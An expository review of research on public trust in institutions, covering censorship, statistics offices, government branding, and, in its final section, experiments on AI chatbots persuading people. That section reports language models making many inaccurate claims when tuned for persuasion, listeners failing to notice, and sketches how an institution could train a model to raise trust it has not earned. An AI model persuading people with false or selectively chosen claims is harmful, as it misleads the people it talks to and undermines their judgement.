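Phone companies choose where to build networks, so some doubt about cause and effect remains. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, removed that doubt by running an experiment. In late 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 who already had tools for getting round China's internet censorship and randomly divided the rest into groups. They gave some groups such a tool free for 18 months. About two-thirds of the students in these groups also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news, first through newsletters and then through four short quizzes. Students earned $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

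Free access alone changed almost nothing. Chen and Yang report that nearly half of the students who received only the tool never turned it on, and those who did spent virtually no time on foreign news sites. The students who also received encouragement started reading the *New York Times* and kept reading it after the payments stopped.

By the end, the students encouraged to read foreign news rated their trust in China's central government 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 than students who had not taken up foreign news. This 21% drop implies a fall from about 7.4 to about 5.8. The OECD counts scores of 6 and above as trust, so the average student would have gone from trusting the government to just below the cut-off. The effect of reading the news was probably larger, since the average includes encouraged students who never read it.

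All the students lived in the same city under the same government for the same 18 months, and they were assigned the tool and the encouragement at random. The higher trust score therefore depended on what students had not read, rather than on any difference in how the government performed.

The experiment doesn't show that 5.8 was the right score and 7.4 the wrong one. The encouraged students did know more. Out of seven quiz questions about recent events that Chinese media had censored, they answered almost one more correctly than the other students did. They were also more likely to have heard of real protest movements, and they did not claim to have heard of one that the researchers had invented. But their average forecast of the Shanghai stock index was less accurate. Chen and Yang paid students for accurate guesses about where the index would stand at the end of 2017, and it closed at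 3,307. The encouraged students had guessed 3,046 on average, which was 261 points too low, while the others had guessed about 3,363, only 56 points too high.

Chen and Yang say they cannot separate informing students from persuading them, because they have no independent measure of the truth. A foreign newspaper that concentrates on a country's problems could lower trust below the level the government deserves, much as a censored newspaper raises it above that level. The experiment does establish that the students' original trust was poorly grounded. On Irzık and Kurtulmus's account, warranted trust needs good evidence, and these students had seen only the evidence that the censors left in place.

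This kind of trust can also last. The tool was free, worked well and took less than a minute to install, but most students ignored the news it let them read. Little of the information spread by word of mouth, either. A student whose roommate followed foreign news and knew about a censored event was on average only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

The students came mostly from one of China's best universities, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other people. About a quarter of them dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in every group. Trust probably didn't fall just because the students became more frank. At the start, Chen and Yang asked half of them directly whether they completely trusted the central government and used a list experiment for the rest. The two methods gave almost the same answer, whereas they differed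 in several of the surveys of the wider Chinese public.

### Trust in Britain's statistics office

People can miss bad news even when nobody censors it. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) produces figures on jobs, prices and population, and publishes its methods and known problems. Every few years the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) surveys the public about the ONS. The latest survey with results reported in Research Live (2024) ran from 4 October to 17 December 2023 and covered 2,634 adults.

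The Office for National Statistics (ONS) scored very highly on trust. In *Public confidence in official statistics*, the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, welcomed the finding that 87% of people, excluding those who answered "don't know", trusted the ONS. Civil Service World's *Public confidence in ONS remains high as trust in civil service dips* reports that 83% thought official statistics were accurate, a higher share than in 2014, 2016, 2018 or 2021.

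Those same months were among the worst in the history of the Labour Force Survey, one of the ONS's main products. The survey asks a sample of households about their work, and the ONS uses the answers to calculate Britain's unemployment rate. Fewer and fewer households had been answering, and in October 2023 the ONS suspended the survey's estimates because it no longer considered them reliable enough. The Bank of England, which looks at the jobs market when it sets interest rates, had to use substitute data. In a June 2025 review, Robert Devereux, a former head of a government department, blamed most of the problems with the main economic statistics on the ONS's own performance.

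Public belief in the accuracy of official statistics was at its highest for a decade just as the ONS withdrew some of its most important figures. City AM's *Confidence in ONS statistics remains high but data issues might pose problems* pointed out the contrast when the results appeared. The reason is probably that hardly anyone could have noticed the problems, since an error in the unemployment rate doesn't delay anybody's pension or lengthen a queue. A quarter of respondents had not heard of the ONS. NatCen's *Public confidence in official statistics* found that 82% of people who had never used official statistics trusted the ONS, though they can have had little to go on except its reputation. Among people who had used them the figure was 99%, but many of them may have looked up only less troubled figures, such as the inflation rate.

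The 87% is easier to defend than the 83%. Research Live reports that the main reason people gave for trusting the ONS was that it has no vested interest in the results and does not manipulate them. That reason concerns honesty, whereas the Labour Force Survey failed on competence. The ONS acted honestly when it withdrew figures that had become unreliable. O'Neill's question, "To do what?", therefore has two answers here. People had good reason to trust the ONS not to manipulate the numbers, but much less reason in late 2023 to trust it to count the unemployed.

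Trust in the ONS either held steady or fell slightly between 2021 and 2023, depending on whether the 2021 figure was 87%, as Research Live reports, or 89%, as Civil Service World reports. Trust in the government fell from 42% to 31% over the same period. The 2023 survey was too early to show any effect of the Devereux review, but the score gave no warning of the problems that led to it.

### Trends over decades

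Valgarðsson, Jennings, Stoker and colleagues pooled thousands of national surveys from 1958 to 2019 for *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (2025), the largest study of long-term trends in trust. They found that trust in parliaments, governments and political parties has generally declined in democracies in recent decades, while trust in the police, the courts and the civil service has held steady or risen. This is compatible with Gallup's finding of no worldwide decline in confidence, since the World Poll began only in 2006 and includes many autocracies.

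The United States has one of the longest records of measured trust. *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* (Shin, 2026) notes that in the 1960s more than 60% of both Democrats and Republicans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time or just about always. From May 2025 to March 2026, the overall share was 17% to 20%, and the share among Republicans, whose party held the presidency, never rose above 34%. Party loyalty can explain the gap in trust between the parties at any given time, but not why trust is so much lower in both parties than it was in the 1960s.

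Worse performance is one possible explanation for the 40-point fall in trust in the federal government. The Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal gave Americans of both parties good reasons to think less of it. But people may also expect more of their government than they did in 1960, or hear more about its failures. The 3G study shows that wider access to information can lower trust without any change in conduct, and Americans' access to information has grown greatly since the 1960s. The fall therefore does not mean that the federal government is much worse than it was under Eisenhower or Kennedy, and part of the earlier trust may have been undeserved.

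The split between elected bodies and bodies that carry out the law is more informative. It fits the finding that 3G had no effect on confidence in the local police, and the OECD's finding that satisfaction with public services is much more closely linked to trust in local government and the civil service than to trust in the national government. Across the OECD countries with full data, satisfaction with administrative services rose from 64% in 2021 to 67% in 2025, while trust in national governments was almost the same in both years. People can judge a passport office by how long their passport takes, but they judge a national government mostly on what they hear about it and whether their own side is in charge.

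### How much of a change reflects performance

No study has produced a general figure for how much of a change in trust performance explains, and a single figure would probably mislead because the answer varies so much between institutions. The OECD has calculated how much of a change in trust goes with changing opinions about governance, but this cannot replace such a figure because it leaves out performance itself. The calculation can also be inaccurate. In the United Kingdom, trust changed less than the change in people's opinions of how they were governed predicted.

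For a national government, a change of up to about five points between two surveys is weak evidence of any change in performance. Sampling error, an election or a change in what people read can each move the score by that much. Larger changes need an explanation, but it may not be performance. Trust in the Greek government fell eight points during an economic recovery, and the Beijing students' trust fell by a fifth with no difference in how they were governed. A collapse on the scale of Greece's between 2004 and 2012, when trust fell by more than 40 points as the economy shrank by a quarter, is clearly mainly a response to failure.

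Small changes in a score are more informative when the respondents have dealt with the institution themselves. If satisfaction among people who renewed a passport this year rises by four points and the sample is large enough, the service has probably improved. A steady score for an institution that few people deal with is the least informative result, because most respondents would give the same answer whether its work was getting better or worse.

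## Can communication raise trust in an institution that performs badly?

Few people see an environment ministry's work directly, so they know it from the news and from its own leaflets, advertisements and web pages. Governments spend heavily on such material. American federal agencies sign contracts worth about 1.5 billion dollars a year for advertising and public relations, according to official figures cited in *Can Government Public Communications Elicit Undue Trust?* (Alon-Barkat, 2019). Most of this material mixes facts and arguments with logos, colours and famous faces. Saar Alon-Barkat, a public administration researcher then at Leiden University, ran an experiment to test how the logos and faces affect trust when the arguments are bad.

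### A weak plan with a familiar logo

In early 2018, Alon-Barkat showed 859 Israeli adults two plans, presented as extracts from the Environmental Protection Ministry's 2018 work programme. One plan was meant to reduce air pollution around Haifa Bay, an industrial area in northern Israel, and the other to reduce household waste and increase recycling. Each plan stated its goal and described two actions in 30 to 50 words each. Every participant saw a strong version of one plan and a weak version of the other.

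The strong versions came from the ministry's real work programme and other official documents. In the strong plan for Haifa Bay, the ministry would inspect factories more often and without warning, raise fines, and keep polluting vehicles out of a "clean-air district". Alon-Barkat invented the weak versions, making them as unsuited to the goal as possible while keeping them believable. In the weak plan, the ministry would cut inspections, lower fines and rely on factories to report their own emissions. It would also spend more on public relations "to improve its image among the residents".

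Some participants, chosen at random, saw both plans in plain black and white. Others saw them with the ministry's real symbols, which were its green colour, its logo of two leaves shaped like hands, and a picture of a well-known comedian from one of its advertising campaigns. The rest saw them with fake symbols, which were blue instead of green, an invented logo, and pictures of strangers. The fake symbols helped separate the effect of familiar symbols from the effect of a better-looking page.

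After each plan, participants rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements included that the actions would help to reach the goal and that the ministry had made an honest attempt to design a good plan. The average of the six answers is the measure of trust. Alon-Barkat's regression gives this equation for it:

trust = 4.408 + 0.174R + 0.146F − 0.756W + 0.374(W × R) + 0.151(W × F)

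R is 1 if the participant saw real symbols, F is 1 if they saw fake symbols, and W is 1 if they saw a weak plan. Each is 0 otherwise. For a strong plan without symbols, all three are 0, so the score is 4.408. For a weak plan with real symbols, R and W are 1 and F is 0, so the score is 4.408 + 0.174 − 0.756 + 0.374 = 4.200. The same arithmetic gives the other scores.

| | Strong plan | Weak plan | Average | Gap |
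|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symbols | 4.41 | 3.65 | 4.03 | 0.76 |
| Fake symbols | 4.55 | 3.95 | 4.25 | 0.60 |
| Real symbols | 4.58 | 4.20 | 4.39 | 0.38 |

The ministry's symbols raised average trust by 0.36 points and halved the gap in trust between strong and weak plans. Most of the gain went to the weak plans, which a minister who judged the design's success by the average alone would miss. Trust in the weak plans rose by 0.55 points, while trust in the strong plans rose by only 0.17, which could easily be chance. Just by adding a logo, a colour and a comedian, the ministry could recover nearly three-quarters of the trust it lost by proposing a weak plan.

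Even without symbols, many participants judged the ministry leniently. Its score fell by only 0.76 points on a seven-point scale when it proposed to stop policing polluters properly.

Familiarity explained only part of the rise. The fake symbols raised average trust by 0.22 points, more than half as much as the real ones, and the difference between the two could be chance. When the plan was weak, the real symbols had a clearer advantage of 0.25 points over the fake ones, though the plausible range runs from almost nothing to about half a point. Some of the extra trust probably came from the page looking professionally made.

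### Why the weak plans gained most

Alon-Barkat explains the result with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. In this model, people who are willing and able to think hard about a message judge it by its arguments, while people who think less rely on simple cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness or the message's length.

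Symbols could raise trust in two ways. People may transfer their liking for a comedian to the ministry without noticing, which psychologists call evaluative conditioning. This should help a good plan about as much as a bad one. Symbols may also make people think less about the plan, either by distracting them or by putting them in a good mood that they do not want to spoil by thinking about bureaucracy. This should mainly help plans that would look bad on closer reading.

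Two measurements suggest that people did think less. Participants who saw the real symbols spent about a fifth less time on each plan than those who saw plain text, typically around 15 seconds instead of 19. They also remembered less when asked which of four items had been in the second plan they read. With real symbols, 57% got the lowest score, compared with 44% with plain text, and 19% correctly identified both items that had been there, compared with 26%.

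Alon-Barkat estimates that shorter reading times account for only about 19% of the extra trust when plans are weak, with a plausible range from 8% to 46%. Reading time is a crude measure of thought, so the true share may be larger, but the transfer of liking could also account for most of the effect.

Alon-Barkat also considers an explanation that doesn't involve distraction. It may be easier to move people from low trust to middling trust than from middling to high. The most distrustful participants did change most. For weak plans, the 25th-percentile trust score rose by a full point with real symbols, while the 75th-percentile score rose by 0.3. Under either explanation, a ministry gains more from its symbols when its plans are bad than when they are good.

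The experiment measured trust within minutes, and Petty and Cacioppo's model predicts that attitudes formed with little thought fade sooner. It also tested only one ministry, whose advertising was unusually popular, and because the logo, colour and comedians always appeared together, their effects can't be separated. Most importantly for institutions that perform badly, the participants were judging promises, and a person who has lived through a failure might be harder to distract from it.

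### People with reason to know better

In an earlier experiment, *Compensating for Poor Performance with Promotional Symbols*, Alon-Barkat and Gilad (2017) studied trust in the Israel Electricity Corporation, a state-owned company that had long used cartoon figures in its campaigns. They compared people who had been through prolonged power cuts with people who had not. Seeing the figures raised trust in the company even among those who had experienced the cuts. The effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), the same size as the average effect of the environment ministry's symbols.

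An experiment on the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, found a larger effect. As Alon-Barkat reports, René Karens and colleagues (2016) asked university students in three European countries about two of the Commission's policy plans. Adding the Commission's logo raised trust by 0.7 standard deviations on average, which would be about one point on the Israeli seven-point scale. It is odd that a logo alone had a much larger effect than a logo, a colour and a comedian together, and students may not respond like other adults. Symbols raised trust in all three experiments, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

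Research on advertising gives some reason to hope that people are harder to sway when a subject affects their own lives. In a 1983 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and David Schumann showed people an advertisement for a new disposable razor. A celebrity's endorsement improved opinions of the razor among people who thought it would be sold only somewhere else. It made no difference to people who expected to find the razor in their own shops, and this group gave much more weight to the quality of the arguments.

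*The emotive effect of government branding on citizens' trust and its boundaries* (Alon-Barkat, 2019) looked for the same protection among the 859 Israelis. Of these, 496 lived, worked or studied in the cities around Haifa Bay, and 363 came from similar cities in central Israel. Haifa Bay has oil refineries, power plants and chemical factories. In 2015 Israel's health ministry published figures showing higher rates of cancer and asthma there than elsewhere, and a year later newspapers reported that babies in the area were being born with smaller heads. The Haifa Bay group rated the air pollution plan as far more relevant to them than the other participants did.

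The real symbols raised trust in the air pollution plan by 0.63 points among people from Haifa Bay, but by only 0.16 points among the others. People from Haifa Bay also paid no more attention to what the plan proposed, since a weak plan lowered trust in the ministry by 0.70 points among them and by 0.78 points among people in the centre.

The larger effect of symbols around Haifa Bay is only borderline statistically significant. It also appeared for the recycling plan, which the two groups found equally relevant, so personal relevance is unlikely to be the cause. People from Haifa Bay trusted the ministry less to begin with, which left more room for trust to rise. The two groups may also differ in ways the survey did not record. Alon-Barkat tried to get around these differences by asking randomly chosen participants about environmental problems where they lived before showing them the plans.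 But the questions did not make the air pollution plan seem more relevant to people from Haifa Bay, so that part of the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of relevance.

Alon-Barkat chose air pollution partly because it is invisible and technically complicated. Living near a refinery gives people a strong motive to judge a clean-air plan accurately but does not teach them how. People may resist symbols better when they can check the work themselves, as they can with a pothole on their street.

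### Showing people real work

An institution can also raise trust by telling people about work it has done. *Surfacing the Submerged State* (Buell, Porter and Norton, 2017) argues that Americans distrust their government partly because they do not see what it does for them. The paper studies a phone app that Boston residents use to report potholes, graffiti and unshovelled pavements. The app marked a report as closed when the city had dealt with it. From September 2014, city workers could also send the resident a photograph of the finished repair.

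In the published version, Buell, Porter and Norton (2021) find that users who received such photographs sent in 60% more requests over the next 13 months than users who did not. Counting requests measures behaviour and so avoids the problems of survey answers, but people may report a pothole without trusting the city very much. The photographs also did not go to users at random, because workers decided when to take one and people who reported more problems had more chances to receive one. Buell, Porter and Norton compared each user's activity before and after the first photograph, which rules out permanent differences between users but not every other explanation.

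The effect was largest among users whose earlier requests had met with at least a moderate response from the city. In the 2017 version's statistical model, the photographs were associated with a lasting increase in requests only among users who had had more than about 60% of their reports closed. The environment ministry's symbols, by contrast, had the largest effect for the worst plans.

A second Boston study measured trust directly. Its 125 participants, whose average age was 23, each saw one of three versions of a website about the city's repairs. All three versions gave the total numbers of requests newly opened, newly closed and still waiting. The plainest had an empty map. Another marked the newly opened and closed requests on the map with coloured pins. People who saw the pins trusted government about a third of a standard deviation more than people who saw the empty map, an increase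 that Buell and colleagues put at 14%.

The third version added red pins for the backlog of unfinished requests, and almost all of the gain disappeared. Buell and colleagues stress that trust did not fall below the level for the empty map, which is encouraging for a city that wants to be open. But the website raised trust only when it left the unfinished work off the map. Every version showed the size of the backlog, so nobody hid it, but people responded to what the map made vivid. These estimates are rough because each group had only about 40 people.

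The 2017 version also describes an experiment that involved no real government work. The researchers showed 554 Americans either a five-minute animated film about "Anytown" or a clip of a computer game. In the film, an imaginary government builds roads and schools, puts out a fire, cleans up pollution and inspects restaurants. Viewers' trust in government rose by 0.24 standard deviations, almost exactly as much as with the Israeli logo and comedians. They also became much less likely to think that the government wastes taxpayers' money, by 0.67 standard deviations. The film may have reminded viewers of services they take for granted, but it contained no information about how much a real government wastes.

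### Good news about slow courts

Pakistan's state courts perform badly by most accounts, which makes them a better test of whether people respond to evidence. Cases take two or three years on average, and many villagers prefer to take disputes to a panchayat, an informal council of village elders. In *Trust in State and Nonstate Actors*, Acemoglu, Cheema and colleagues (2020) visited men in rural Punjab and truthfully told some of them that, under a new policy, courts in the district of Multan had resolved 6,000 pending cases in two months and reduced their backlog by 20%. The policy now applied in the listeners' own district, where it might clear most pending cases within a year. Almost none of the men had heard this before.

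The researchers asked the men how likely they were to use the state courts, on a scale from 0 to 10, both before and after the news. The average rose from 4.1 to 4.9. The men also played two games for real money. In one, each received 250 rupees, about two-thirds of a day's earnings, and could keep it or give some to a fund that would help others use the courts. In the other, they could invest in a neighbour's court case, expecting a return that depended on how effective the courts were. After the news, they gave about 15% more to the fund and invested about 13% more.

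People sometimes change their answers to please a researcher. To check for this, Acemoglu and colleagues had surveyors tell another group only that they personally liked the state system but did not know how well it was doing. The praise raised the expected use of the courts by 0.3 points, about a third as much as the news had. In the games, where money was at stake, it raised contributions by only about two rupees, too little to distinguish from chance, compared with about fifteen for the news.

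Other results suggest that the men were weighing evidence. They responded more strongly when the news came from a source they considered more credible. In smaller pilot studies, true bad news about the courts lowered trust by about as much as good news raised it.

The good news gave the men a good reason to trust the state courts more, and they did, but they also came to trust the panchayats less, even though the message contained no information about them. They gave and invested about 10% less for the panchayats and thought them less effective. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that people who expect to use one institution more convince themselves that its rival is worse.

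The men in Punjab heard the news because a surveyor came to their door, but most people are free to ignore such information, as the Beijing students ignored foreign news they could read for free. In *Restoring Trust in Public Institutions*, Briscese and Grignani (2024) tested information that people could skip. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, they asked a sample of Americans to estimate the number of COVID deaths. Half of the participants received an optional link to the official count by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Four months later, 18% of those who had received the link reported higher trust in the CDC, compared with 12% of the others. They were also slightly better informed about deaths (56% answered correctly, against 52%) and more likely to have taken a COVID test.

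A second experiment, in 2024, suggests that the information has to be useful. Briscese and Grignani gave some participants a link to the Environmental Protection Agency's data on their local air quality, and gave others a link for finding the agency's regional office. Both groups had contact with the agency, but people who looked up their air quality were more likely to believe that the agency improved their lives and was free from political influence.

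These effects are modest. The rise in trust in the CDC lasted for months, but nobody knows whether the Israeli ministry's symbols still had any effect the next day. A working website is also limited evidence, because someone who looks up a death count learns that the CDC can provide useful figures, but not whether its advice about the disease is sound.

### Informing people or bypassing their judgement

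Communication informs people when it gives them evidence about an institution's competence, honesty or reliability and leaves them to weigh it. Their trust should then rise or fall depending on how favourable the evidence is. Communication bypasses people's judgement when it raises trust without offering such evidence, or when it makes them less likely to notice the evidence they have. The news about Pakistan's courts mostly informed people. The Israeli ministry's use of comedians mostly bypassed people's judgement, because a comedian's popularity has no bearing on whether factories should report their own emissions.

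Knowing that the ministry really wrote a plan to cut inspections is no reason to trust the plan more. A logo is evidence that a document is genuine, and readers may reasonably doubt an unmarked page. But if the logo had worked only as proof of origin, it should have helped the strong plans at least as much as the weak ones.

Alon-Barkat offers a better defence, which is that many people underrate public bodies out of habit and discount good news about them, so symbols might bring trust closer to what these bodies deserve. This could be true of a competent agency with a bad reputation. In the experiment, however, the symbols had little effect when the plans were strong. A competent agency using symbols to correct an unfair reputation would therefore gain little trust, and much less than an incompetent agency would.

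True information can also create undue trust if someone selects it carefully. Boston's map of recent repairs contained nothing false, and people could weigh what they saw, but they trusted government more when the map did not show the backlog. The news from Multan was also true, but a court system can cut its backlog in one district while people in other districts wait for years. For trust to be warranted, people need a fair sample of the institution's work, including its failures, but an institution that performs badly has little reason to provide one.

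An institution that performs badly can therefore raise trust in itself without improving, at least briefly and modestly. The Israeli experiments used the same few symbols for everyone. Alon-Barkat warned in 2019 that artificial intelligence would make it easier to tailor messages and symbols to particular groups and individuals.

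## How far can AI persuasion move trust in institutions?

Unlike the logos and comedians in Alon-Barkat's experiments, which were the same for every reader, a chatbot can reply to a sceptic's particular objection in seconds, and can do this for thousands of people at once. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write from huge amounts of text. Many experiments have measured how conversations with chatbots change political opinions, and a few have directly measured trust in an institution.

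### Rumours about a national election

The most direct test took place in the two weeks before the November 2024 US presidential election. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tried to protect 5,432 registered voters against false claims of fraud. Prebunking means answering a false claim before people meet it, in the hope that they will resist it. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the answers. Nearly nine in ten participants talked to a chatbot, and the rest read an article with the same content.

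A randomly chosen half of the participants received answers to rumours about either illegal voting or inaccurate voter rolls. The other half received AI-written material on neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumours, for instance that thousands of non-citizens had voted in Nevada. Afterwards, they rated their confidence from 0 to 10 that ballots across the country would be counted accurately.

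Prebunking raised this confidence by 0.16 points, from a starting average of about 7. The rise was largest among Republicans, who started lowest, at 5.8, and gained 0.25 points. Both the prebunked group and the comparison group read the rumours before they answered, so part of the difference may be a fall in confidence that prebunking prevented.

A rise of 0.16 points would add roughly 2.4 percentage points to the trust score in the OECD's survey. That rise is equivalent to 16 in every 100 people moving up one step on the scale, and only the 15% who answer 5 would cross the cut-off for trust by doing so. The estimate assumes that they are as likely to move as everyone else. The Beijing students who read foreign news moved ten times as far on a scale of the same length, but over 18 months rather than in one sitting.

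The rise was also limited to the messages' subject. The rumours described fraud large enough to swing whole states, and prebunking did not detectably change people's confidence that officials would count their own ballot or their county's ballots. People who weigh evidence should respond this way.

Linegar and colleagues also built the chatbot to stick to facts, and did not instruct it to raise confidence by whatever means worked. It followed a script, could answer users' questions along the way, and drew on the prebunking articles and information from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Researchers have found little systematic evidence of significant fraud in recent American elections, so the extra confidence was probably deserved.

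Linegar and colleagues surveyed 4,385 of the participants again about a week after the vote, which Donald Trump had won. The prebunking's effect on confidence in the national count had shrunk to 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The election result had moved confidence much more, though it had not changed how carefully the ballots were counted. Voters trust the count more when their own side wins, which political scientists call the winner effect. Compared with Democrats who had the same earlier confidence and similar backgrounds, Republicans were 0.18 points less confident just before the vote and 0.82 points more confident just after it. That one-point swing is about six times the immediate effect of the prebunking.

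Beliefs about the rumours were more stable. People who had received the answers agreed with the rumours less than the others did, by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10 at first and 0.20 points after the election. They were also more doubtful about rumours on the topic that their messages had not covered, by nearly half a point both times. A person can keep believing that dead people do not vote, regardless of who wins, but their general rating of the election depends heavily on the winner.

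### Looking things up with a chatbot

Trust might also change as a side effect of ordinary chatbot use. In a survey of British adults just after the general election of July 2024, 32% of chatbot users had asked a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report this figure in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. To test the effects of such use, they asked 1,147 people to research subjects such as immigration and climate change, some with a chatbot and some with a search engine. Before and after, participants rated how far they agreed with statements of trust or distrust in institutions, experts, the media and technology.

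Both groups became better informed by about the same amount. Neither group's trust changed detectably, although the estimate leaned slightly towards less distrust. In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue for one side of each issue, and it changed beliefs no more than the ordinary version did. But it was arguing about policies and wasn't instructed to defend any institution. The experiments suggest that looking things up with a chatbot for twenty minutes leaves trust roughly unchanged. We can learn little from them about what a chatbot designed to raise trust could do.

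### Persuasion about policies

Researchers have put far fewer limits on AI systems when the subject is political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade them of a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Across the conditions tested, the conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

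In these experiments, tailoring arguments to each listener added less than half a point to the AI's persuasive effect, even when the model knew a person's age, party and reasons for their opinion. Many people fear this kind of persuasion, as Alon-Barkat did in 2019. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could had an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6. Moral appeals and a technique based on sympathetic listening did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

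Extra training helped too. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, free model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies varied less.

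The same method would work with trust as the target. A ministry that had records of conversations, with a rating of trust before and after each, could train a model to predict changes in trust instead of changes in opinion. The effects might not be as large, but neither cost nor technique would prevent the ministry from trying.

### Persuasive settings and false claims

The instruction to use facts worked because it led the models to make more claims. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but many of those claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a web-searching AI system to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They then estimated what would happen with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

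| | Average settings | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim per conversation at average settings and between six and seven at the most persuasive ones. The listener also hears about three times as many accurate claims, so someone who is persuaded may come away with more true beliefs and more false ones than before.

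Hackenburg and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed one thing at a time. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model made the smaller models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

Inaccuracy doesn't seem to make the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model told to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. Developers also have some control over accuracy. Training the models to imitate successful earlier conversations raised the share of accurate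 claims by almost five percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same.

Listeners' own judgment offers little protection against inaccurate claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned just as much when the claims were inaccurate. Some models in this later study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

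If the same holds for conversations about institutions, the risk of misplaced trust is greatest for the institutions that perform worst. A chatbot can defend a fast and fair court system with many true facts, but it would have to select its facts very carefully or invent some to defend a slow and corrupt one, and its listeners would probably not notice. Trust in the bad courts could then rise about as much as trust in the good ones, and people would be no better at telling which courts deserve it. This is an inference from studies of policy opinions, in which participants did not judge courts.

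### AI against professional persuaders

Institutions already employ people to argue for them, so AI matters most if it does the job better or more cheaply. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. It beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

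The AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had been practising against it.

AI also led people to give more money to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a conversation about something unrelated, and talking with AI raised it by 21 pence. This is evidence that people were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

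*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

Most of the effect fades, however. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 people who had taken part five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate four and a half months later.

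An institution would have to keep repeating such conversations to gain lasting trust, but it could more easily raise just its score by holding them shortly before a survey. The OECD and Gallup run their surveys at predictable times of year.

### From opinions to trust

On a single scale from 0 to 10, the immediate effects on opinions differ widely from those on trust.

| What the AI tried to change | Immediate effect | Source |
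|---|---|---|
| American voters' confidence in the national count | 0.16 | Linegar and colleagues |
| American voters' support for a presidential candidate | almost 0.4 | PsyPost |
| British adults' agreement with a policy, average settings | 0.94 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| British adults' agreement with a policy, most persuasive settings | 1.59 | Hackenburg and colleagues |

The figure for candidates comes from an experiment described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, in which a chatbot spent about six minutes arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Only the figure for the national count measures confidence in an institution, and it comes from a system restricted to a factual script. The differences between the rows may therefore reflect the system, the subject or the country.

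How far AI can persuade people may depend on the subject. Few people have thought much about most of the 707 policies, while nearly every American voter had a settled view of Harris and Trump. Trust in a national government is more like a view of a candidate than a view of a policy, because it depends so much on who is in office. A persuasive chatbot might therefore raise it by a few tenths of a point, which is much less than the winner effect.

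Changing people's opinions may also not improve their view of the people on the other side. Argyle et al. (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI message and found that all of them changed attitudes to policy, but their effects on "democratic reciprocity", the respect people are willing to give political opponents, were weaker and inconsistent. Similarly, someone might come to agree with a ministry's recycling plan and still think the ministry is dishonest.

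It may be easier to weaken an attitude than to strengthen one. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether a chatbot could do either to people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy. The chatbot made people less sure of their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them surer. If trust behaves similarly, a government could use AI to soften firm distrust but not to create firm trust. A hostile campaign could also use it to weaken trust that an institution had earned.

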